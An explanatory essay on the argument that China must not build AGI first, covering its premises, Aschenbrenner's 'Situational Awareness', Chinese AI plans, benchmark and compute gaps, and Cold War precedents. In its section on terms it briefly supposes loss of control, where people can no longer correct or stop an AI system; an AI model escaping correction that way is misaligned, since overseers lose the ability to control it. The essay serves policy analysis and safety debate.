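# The argument that China must not reach AGI first, and its critics

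## The argument and where it came from

Many American officials and AI executives argue that China must not be the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. They conclude that the United States must stay ahead. The argument affects how fast American companies build AI, which chips China may buy, and whether the two governments can agree on any limits.

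In September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). The two countries' leaders were due to meet within weeks, so a hard line was also useful in diplomacy. Two months later Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Amodei also stands to gain. Anthropic sells some of the world's most capable models, and he wants Washington to keep its limits on chip sales to China, which hold back some of Anthropic's competitors.

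The two statements sound alike, but Amodei offered his as a reason against stopping AI development, and in the next sentence he called for slowing it down. Breaking the argument into parts helps show why the same fear can lead to quite different advice.

### Five premises

Speakers rarely state the whole argument. Written out, it has five premises:

1. China is trying to build AGI and could get there first.
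2. Being first brings a large and lasting advantage.
3. A Chinese lead would be far worse than an American one.
4. Going faster prevents a Chinese lead at an acceptable cost in safety.
5. No slower course, whether the United States takes it alone or by agreement, would do as well.

Belief in a lasting advantage from reaching AGI first usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology entrepreneur who rejects the race framing, described Washington's version of this idea in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. Whoever gets to AGI first sets it to work on improving itself, so that progress runs at the speed of software instead of human programmers. If this works, a lead of a few months can grow into a huge lead in capability,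 perhaps even a decisive strategic advantage, which is one large enough to dominate all rivals. If it doesn't, AGI might spread more like electricity did, and Graylin's interviewer doubted that anyone won the electricity race.

The argument is specifically American because it assumes that a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define a more general position, "AGI Racing", as the view that any major AI power serves its own interest by speeding up before its competitors can. Planners in Beijing and Washington could equally hold this view. But someone in a third country, such as Brazil, has reason to care which of them wins only if one victory would be worse than the other.

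Premise 4, about speed, combines the claims that American speed will keep China behind and that the resulting loss of safety is tolerable. The first claim may be false, since faster American work also speeds up China if Chinese spies or companies can copy what American labs discover. Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because it requires racing to be better than every alternative, including modest ones such as a delay of a few months for testing. Showing that a treaty with China would be difficult is therefore not enough.

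### The terms, and the trouble with "first"

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Building one takes a great deal of compute, which is why chips come up so often in this debate. Officials partly decide which models count as frontier models. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that, under a voluntary US framework, the National Security Agency will classify new models with a secret government benchmark.

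Superintelligence is AI that is far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. The term became ambiguous in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". As Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, the order gives the new term the meaning that US law already gives AI, which includes software as ordinary as a shop's recommendation system. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, got 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress. Days before the order, Croxton (2026) pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the name already had a technical meaning. American statements from that autumn onwards therefore need careful reading, because an official who announces a dialogue on "super intelligence" is referring to AI in general.

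Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Amodei ties that risk to how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. None of these factors depends on the developer's nationality as such. A country could reach AGI first and then lose control of it, in which case its lead would benefit no one.

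AGI has no agreed definition. Graylin describes it as intelligence at the level of the average person, enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. In The Wire China, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who study AI governance, say it is most commonly defined as AI that at least equals people on most cognitive tasks and so creates crucial strategic advantages for whoever gets there first. Anyone who accepts that definition has already accepted the second premise.

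Without a definition of AGI, it is hard to say what being "first" would mean. Capabilities arrive at different times; Amodei writes of AI overtaking people "in domain after domain". One country might have the best programming model while the other has the best robots, or one might have the strongest system in a laboratory while the other runs weaker systems in every factory. Which of these counts as being first depends on why being first is supposed to matter. If the advantage comes from recursive self-improvement, the important date is when AI can do AI research without people, even if it is still bad at other work, such as accounting. If the advantage comes from economic output, there may be no specific date that matters.

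Outsiders might not notice when someone builds AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critic's essay from mid-2025, warns that leading American developers are moving towards keeping their most advanced capabilities to themselves, which makes it harder for other governments to judge how close anyone is to AGI. The critic thinks this uncertainty could lead the American or Chinese government to consider attacking the other's data centres. That is speculation, but it could happen before anyone builds AGI, if one government believed the other was about to.

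### Three conclusions

People draw at least three conclusions from the premises, and these need different support. The boldest is that the United States should race at full speed. A more cautious one is that it should keep a lead but give up part of it for safety, for instance by holding back for some months at a dangerous stage while China catches up a little. The most modest is that it should not stop alone.

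| Premise | Race at full speed | Keep a lead and spend part of it | Do not stop alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. China could get there first | Yes, and soon | Yes, but not immediately | Only that China would get there eventually |
| 2. Being first brings a lasting advantage | Yes, even with a short lead | Yes | Only that falling far behind would be very costly |
| 3. A Chinese lead would be far worse | Yes | Yes | Yes |
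| 4. Speed works at an acceptable cost | Yes | Only until the lead is comfortable | No |
| 5. No slower course does as well | Yes | Only that an early agreement would fail | Only that a one-sided halt would do worse |

Racing at full speed makes sense only if a short lead is decisive. Otherwise the United States could accept a delay of a few months for testing.

Spending part of a lead works only if China is close enough to pose a threat but far enough behind that the United States has months to spare. Two officials who agree on everything else should therefore recommend different policies if one estimates the gap at two months and the other at two years. Choosing the right policy depends heavily on measuring the gap correctly and on predicting whether it will stay the same size once AI starts to speed up its own development.

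The case against the United States stopping alone is much more modest than the case for racing. If the United States halted for good, even an unhurried Chinese programme would eventually overtake it, so it hardly matters whether China is racing today. The argument is also compatible with slowing down, strict testing, and a treaty under which both countries stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that racing greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability; that winning may not bring complete domination; and that cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence, would secure most of the benefits at far less risk. These are all objections to racing at full speed, but they do little to weaken the case against stopping alone, since both writers recommend cooperation rather than a one-sided American halt.

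In public debate, people often argue that America shouldn't stop alone, which is fairly easy to defend, and then ask for something that would be justified only if America should race at full speed. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accuse American AI companies of doing roughly this by citing the danger of Chinese AGI when they lobby against regulation.

### From misuse to China

In July 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The goal gave Americans a date to worry about, though the plan was far more about the AI industry than AGI. That same year Amodei warned that competition between the US and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review essay cites this remark against his later position.

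Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from people who were writing about other questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed decisive strategic advantage while asking how openly developers should work. Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and Jack Clark drew attention to compute in a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI. According to the Cairo Review essay, a general concern about misuse in 2021 and 2022 then narrowed to China, as an authoritarian state that might misuse AI and might use AGI as a strategic tool if it got there first. In October 2022 the Biden administration introduced broad export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

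OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the controls. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke date the public talk of a race to AGI from that release, but Washington had already turned its attention to China. The Cairo Review essay, written by a committed opponent of the controls, puts a lot of weight on the influence of a few funders and think tanks. That claim deserves some caution, but the order of events doesn't depend on it.

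### Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest statement of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. After OpenAI fired him, he founded an AGI investment fund and launched it alongside the essay, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. He therefore had both inside knowledge and a financial interest in the subject. Aschenbrenner thought AGI was "strikingly plausible" by 2027 and expected superintelligence about a year later. The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* bases its case for beating China on that timetable.

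The argument begins with military power. According to Aschenbrenner, superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War of 1991 to show how much a technological lead matters. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition, whose weapons he treats as 20 to 30 years ahead, won the ground war in 100 hours. 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. If technology advances ten times faster than usual, 20 to 30 years of progress would take two or three, so a lead of two or three years in superintelligence would give about the same advantage as the coalition had over Iraq. He thinks it would be enough even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find submarines and swarms of tiny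 drones could sabotage missiles. If AI improves itself very rapidly, a lead of months might be enough.

The Gulf War supports only part of this argument, because it shows what a lead of decades can do in a conventional war. The tenfold speed-up is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner grants that unknown frictions could slow progress.

He then explains how China could compete, a prospect he thought many people were complacent about. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, which were two generations behind the best but in his view good enough, though they cost two to three times as much for the same performance. He expected electricity to become a tighter bottleneck than chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. America's advantage was in algorithms, and he guessed that within a few years it might be worth as much as having a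 computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. But security at American labs was so poor that Chinese spies could steal the algorithms, or simply the finished model. His belief that China could get there first depends heavily on this poor security, and the remedy he argues for most strongly is to lock down the labs.

Aschenbrenner fears a Chinese victory mainly because AGI might make a dictatorship permanent, rather than because he believes Americans have better values. Coups and popular revolts have threatened dictators throughout history, but a ruler whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed would have to fear neither. Aschenbrenner values democracy as a way of correcting mistakes, because he doesn't know what the right values are. He also admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. Much of this reasoning applies to any government with such power. He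 concedes that anyone would find the temptation hard to resist, and he trusts the design of the American constitution to restrain American leaders.

Aschenbrenner does not conclude that the United States should race at full speed to the end. His chapter summary in For Our Posterity's *Situational Awareness* describes reliable control of AI much smarter than people as an unsolved technical problem. He writes that solving it might require a six-month delay at the critical stage, or a large share of the available compute. America could "cash in" part of a two-year lead for this purpose, but if the lead were only two months, fear of China would push it to keep going without a pause.

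He calls the hope for an early safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could gain too much by cheating. Late in the Cold War, arms control left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a country that secretly built more could not escape retaliation. But if a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could win by secretly breaking the treaty. He therefore proposes making a deal with China later, once an American victory is clear. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and China would accept rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

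It is hard to see why Beijing would wait for that offer. It would have to rely on a promise from a rival that it knew would soon be able to destroy China's nuclear forces. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes during this period. The plan depends on China not acting during the years when it has most reason to, which is a serious weakness, and a bigger American lead does not obviously fix it.

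*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related complaint that the essay helps bring about the dangerous race it claims to describe, because it teaches readers to treat AI as a matter of national survival when they might otherwise have treated it as a threat to all of humanity. Dubach later reviewed the essay's dated forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls, for example, did not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner had expected. The argument about China also relies on political forecasts, about what Beijing will do and whether a treaty could hold.

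### From DeepSeek to the statements of 2026

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, shortly after its V3 model. Both camps found support in the release. The critic in the Cairo Review took the models as proof that Chinese firms could build advanced AI despite the export controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had over-hyped DeepSeek, and said that it might become a closer competitor if it had "arbitrarily large amounts of compute", which is a reason to keep the controls. The release can't settle the dispute, since nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with all the chips it wanted, but it did make it harder to claim that China couldn't compete. Also in January 2025, Trump signed an order making it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025).

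By 2026 the language had become blunter. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Two days later Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America the "superhero" of the contest and China the "supervillain" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026, *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn*). Others in Washington's policy circles were more skeptical, including Kyle Chan, who said in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* that the race framing oversimplifies what is going on. David Edelman saw a real political and economic drive to race in China, but thought the race on the American side looked more like a justification for policies already chosen.

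Bessent, meanwhile, was discussing AI guardrails with Beijing. He said he did not think the talks would be happening if China were in the lead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In November, two months after his warning that nothing else would matter, he described a dialogue in which the two governments would compare how they test models and tell each other about serious incidents. Neither side promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent's approach resembles Aschenbrenner's, in which the United States first secures the lead and then makes a deal. But Aschenbrenner wanted to withhold the offer until the United States had clearly won, while these talks began when Bessent was still warning that it might lose.

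## Whether China is trying to build AGI, and how close it is

The first premise is that China is trying to build AGI and is close enough to succeed before the United States. Either claim could be true without the other. The premise also treats China as a single actor, though the Communist Party's leaders and the heads of Chinese AI companies talk about AGI differently.

### What Beijing plans for

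In 2017 the State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). Its AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is also mostly economic. It covers the use of AI in science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government, and its main targets are usage rates for AI agents and smart devices of above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. A government that expected AGI within a few years would probably have chosen different targets.

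The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, continues in this direction. In its recommendations for the plan, the Party called for AI Plus across the economy and listed robots and brain-computer interfaces among the industries of the future. In July 2025, Xi Jinping complained that provinces were all rushing into the same few industries, including AI.

China's leaders sometimes use a term that can mean AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, a group of about two dozen top officials, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often write "artificial general intelligence", but the phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The Politburo met five months after ChatGPT came out and didn't define the term, so either reading is possible.

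In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race between the United States and China began as a Western fiction. He and Kristy Loke set out much of the evidence in The Wire China. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers, they write, doubt that AGI is imminent and think that today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. The leaders want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. In April 2025 China passed a law promising private companies stronger protection, which would be unusual if it were preparing a state-run crash programme.

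*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as calling it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. This makes the fiction more dangerous, because if American officials keep telling Beijing that the winner takes everything, Beijing may come to believe them. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about the effects of such rhetoric in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), a year after China released its national plan.

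The best reply comes from researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), though they were responding to Eric Schmidt, the former CEO of Google, and Jack Shanahan, a retired general. Schmidt and Shanahan had praised China for applying AI throughout society while America fixated on AGI. CSET agrees that China is ahead in applying AI, but says the state has "by no means de-emphasized" its pursuit of AGI. The state also backs several routes to AGI, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, brain-computer interfaces, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think the embodied route is the most likely to reach an early form of AGI, because a machine in the real world never runs out of data and can keep learning.

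If they are right, a policy of putting robots into factories is also a policy for reaching AGI, and the AI Plus targets are weaker evidence of Beijing's aims than they seem. But almost any Chinese AI policy would then count as pursuing AGI. China's route also matters, because the fear of a short lead depends on AI that speeds up AI research, and a factory robot that learns on the job doesn't obviously lead to that.

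### What the companies say

The heads of some Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that his goal was AGI, and that it might take two, five or ten years. He said the company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, made AGI the company's primary objective in early 2025, as Amadori and colleagues note. Alibaba announced at the same time that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. By September, Wu was describing AGI as only a starting point on the way to superintelligence.

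Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, to build AGI. One of his milestones was a system that could keep improving itself without human input, which is close to what worries Americans most. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, has been more cautious. In 2025 he said that AI might surpass people in some respects by 2030 but would probably fall far short in many others.

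Talk of AGI attracts investors and researchers in Beijing just as it does in San Francisco, and Zhipu was preparing to sell shares to the public when Zhang spoke. Liang had less need to attract investors, because his own hedge fund was paying for DeepSeek at the time. It seems that several capable Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, with encouragement from a government that mainly wants economic growth. This is enough to support the modest claim that China would eventually build AGI if the United States stopped for good. It gives much weaker support to the claim that China is making an all-out national effort that the United States can beat only with one of its own.

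### How Chinese officials and experts answer

Chinese officials reject the race framing, though state media don't always avoid it. Dario Amodei had called for slowing down only as far as America's lead allowed. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, responded in September 2026 that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" served no one's interest. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), a report for the state-run Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang, an expert on America at Fudan University. Xin complains that Washington is putting the containment of China ahead of safety, and says AI rules should not become a way to lock in an existing lead. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, says in the same report that the United States will not be able to hold China back.

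A more developed version appeared in Beijing Review, a state magazine. The social scientist Edemilson Paraná (2026), in *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor*, accepts that the rivalry is real but, like Ó hÉigeartaigh, thinks that talk of a race can create one. Paraná compares this to a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps look like threats to another, which responds in kind. American chip limits push China towards self-reliance, and Washington then sees Chinese progress as a reason to tighten the limits.

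Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, report that when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua celebrated the model as an "arrival out of nowhere" that had put China in front. They also report that American officials saw the Nvidia chips behind R1 as evidence that export controls were leaking, while Xinhua saw them as proof that the blockade had failed. Engineers on the Chinese forum Zhihu pointed out that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

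Official denials that China is racing to build AGI are weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. A government with no interest in a race would deny being in one, but so would a government that was behind and wanted Washington to relax its chip controls. State planning documents are better evidence, because local officials have to act on them.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Evaluators measure the gap in months by taking a Chinese model's score, finding the first American model that reached it, and counting the time between the two. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The research group Epoch AI uses its own indexes, one for general ability and one for cybersecurity, and lists its estimates by date in *Open-weight models*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026)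 and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), each run their own tests. AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026.

Most of these studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, this comes close to comparing the two countries' best models.

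| Date | Measured by | Models and skills | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight models, general ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
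| October 2026 | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | About 3 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, it matched GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison. But on a programming test that CAISI built and never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

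CAISI borrows its method from school exams. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, then estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. A model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between them:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

CAISI then converts ability into a score. DeepSeek V4 Pro got about 800 and GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. The formula assumes that a single number can describe a model's ability. CAISI also gives each of its five fields equal weight, so weak results in cybersecurity lower the overall score.

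CAISI is part of the US government, which often says America is winning, but it chose its tests before seeing the results, and other work also finds Chinese models behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the questions, so the larger gap on private tests is probably the better guide.

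The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Raschka found that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. Measured to 23 October, when Moonshot first sold access to the model, the gap was 52 days. Artificial Analysis rated Kimi above every American model except Claude Opus 5.5 that day, as Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A gap measured just after a major Chinese release therefore makes China look closer than it is on average.

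Chinese models have been weaker at hacking than the best American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a separate test with 41 real flaws in browser software, the best American models took full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

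Still, the lag is short enough that dangerous abilities spread quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic announced the first model that could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Anthropic researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that Zhipu's open-weight model had strong abilities of the same kind.

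These comparisons cover only models that companies have announced or released, and nobody outside the labs knows how the best unreleased systems compare. American labs could be further ahead than the table shows. Chinese labs may also start to hold more back, since several have begun to keep their best models closed. If the gap is three to eight months, the six-month delay Leopold Aschenbrenner thought safety might require could use up most or all of it.

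### Why the compute gap is so much larger

The gap looks very different in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter US export controls, cites an estimate that such controls would raise the ratio to about 11 to 1. It also cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

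The Huawei figure measures how much China can make for itself, so it excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies have bought or rented. It also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which add to the American total. Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, but Chinese executives also describe the shortage as severe. In January 2026, Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% at most.

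China can be only a few months behind with a seventh of the compute partly because no single model uses all of a country's chips. American companies spread their chips across several competing labs and use many of them to serve customers. A Chinese lab can get close to the frontier if it concentrates enough chips on one training run, even if it then struggles to serve as many users.

Some Chinese companies also use chips that the national figures leave out. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which American rules did not then cover. Others smuggle them. US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

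Labs can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training their own model to produce similar answers. Their model acquires some of the stronger one's abilities, and they avoid much of the work of discovering what a good answer looks like. Because American companies don't sell their models in China, a Chinese lab has to disguise who is asking. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

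Chinese companies dispute how much distillation matters. Moonshot denies that it distilled Kimi K3 and credits the model's progress to original changes in its design. After American companies tightened their defences against distillation, Chinese labs went quiet for two months, and many people took the silence as an admission of copying. In October 2026 the Chinese commentator She Zongming (2026) argued in *Two Quiet Months for Chinese Models: Has Kimi K3.1 Pro Saved Face?* that the arrival of K3.1 Pro shows Chinese labs can advance without copying. But Moonshot could have collected useful data before the defences were strengthened, so a single release can't settle the question. If Chinese labs have been relying on distillation, they should fall further behind American labs over the next few generations of models.

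Skill and openness explain part of the rest. Even Anthropic describes the researchers in Chinese labs as world-class. They read the same papers as American researchers, and when one Chinese lab publishes its methods and weights, the others can build on them. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model released in November 2025, it noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working near the frontier.

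A lab that learns from American models can keep up as they improve, but copying them won't put it ahead. It will also have less to learn from if American companies stop releasing their best work. The small gap, measured in months, is therefore poor evidence that China could reach AGI first. To do that, Chinese labs would need to make more of the discoveries themselves, despite having far fewer chips, unless the United States slowed down or one of China's other routes to AGI turned out better than expected. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) predicts that the long-term gap will depend more on economics than on ability. That also favours the Americans as long as their companies earn far more from AI and can spend the money on compute.

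### Two rivals that Americans misjudged

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined earlier fears of this kind in a 2022 essay, *Are you really in a race?* Twice in the twentieth century, able and well-meaning Americans believed they were racing a dictatorship to build a decisive weapon, when the dictatorship had in fact chosen not to race.

The first race was for the atomic bomb. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, saw that it might lead to a bomb. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that Einstein signed. Their fear that Germany might build a bomb was reasonable, since it had some of the world's best physicists and had just stopped selling uranium from the mines it had seized in Czechoslovakia.

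But early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. That June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, heard the physicist Werner Heisenberg's assessment and approved only modest funding. The Manhattan Project began in earnest the same summer. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 130,000 people at its peak.

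The Americans did not find out until November 1944, when a scientific intelligence team captured German papers in Strasbourg. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the project the next month because he no longer saw a reason for it, but almost everyone else carried on. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany had surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

The "missile gap" began with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in October 1957 on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads between continents. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. Daniel Ellsberg, then a nuclear planner at the RAND Corporation, believed the gap was real and worked on the problem. He later recalled that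 in August 1961 the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers and missiles, thought the Soviets had about 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

That September, photographs from the first spy satellites lowered the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States had around 40 missiles, so the gap was in America's favour. The Kennedy administration went ahead with a large build-up anyway.

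Germany did have excellent physicists, and Soviet rockets could reach America, but the Americans misjudged how both rivals had chosen to use those abilities. The 1958 estimate described what the Soviets could build, and many people treated it as a forecast of what they would build. It is easy to make the same mistake with China, because its labs are clearly capable and its government's intentions are much harder to read. It also matters who makes the estimate. The Air Force, which gave some of the highest missile counts, stood to receive much of the money for new missiles.

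The comparison has limits. American evaluators can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and test it, whereas the US couldn't count Soviet missiles until it had spy satellites. Chinese companies have also said openly that they want AGI, while Germany had quietly given up on building an atomic bomb. And Szilárd was right to worry, given what he knew in 1939. A supporter of the argument can fairly answer that wasting effort on an imaginary race is better than losing a real one, provided that racing isn't too dangerous.

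In both of Belfield's cases, the fear also turned out to be exaggerated. But Americans underestimated how close the Soviet Union was to an atomic bomb. In July 1949 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested a bomb in August 1949. The United States had started the Manhattan Project to beat Germany, but the project also helped the Soviet Union catch up. Spies in it passed the Soviets the American design, and their first bomb closely copied it.

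## What reaching AGI first would be worth

The second premise of the argument is that AGI would be different from the atomic bomb, and that whoever builds AGI first will gain a large and lasting advantage. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but in that time it neither conquered the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building its own.

The extreme version of this is a decisive strategic advantage, a term from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom uses it only for technology and other strengths sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". A leader could have such an advantage without using it, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of his chapter on the subject. A leader that did use it could set up what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single body that makes the big decisions for the whole world. EA Forum's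 *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination is harder to achieve than destruction, since it may require being safe from attack by every rival.

An ordinary lead is much weaker than a decisive one. It can bring better weapons, more customers and a stronger negotiating position, but rivals can still refuse the leader's demands while they catch up. In Bostrom's historical examples, the leading project was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thinks a lead of that size could become decisive if AI improved fast enough, because a project that started only slightly later might still be far behind when the leader reached superintelligence.

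### How a lead could grow

Suppose two labs do research at the same speed and one is six months ahead. The leader then automates enough of its work to go four times as fast. Over the next six months, it makes as much progress as it used to make in two years, while the follower makes six months' worth and reaches the same level of automation. The follower then speeds up too. It is still six months behind, but closing that gap would have taken two years at the original speed.

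The general rule is simple:

$$G = s \times d$$

Here d is the follower's delay, s is how many times faster research has become, and G is the gap in capability, measured in time at the old speed. If research stays four times faster, the gap stays at two years. The gap keeps widening only if s keeps rising, as it would under recursive self-improvement. At ten times the old speed, a six-month delay would produce a five-year gap.

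Copying and theft shrink d. A follower that can reproduce each advance after three months is one year behind instead of two. If it can obtain each new model within about six weeks, it is no further behind than it was before the speed-up. But stolen models are less useful to a country with fewer chips, because it can run fewer copies of them.

The fourfold speed-up is only an illustration. In August 2026 Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). At just under double speed, a six-month lead would equal a little less than a year of research at the old speed.

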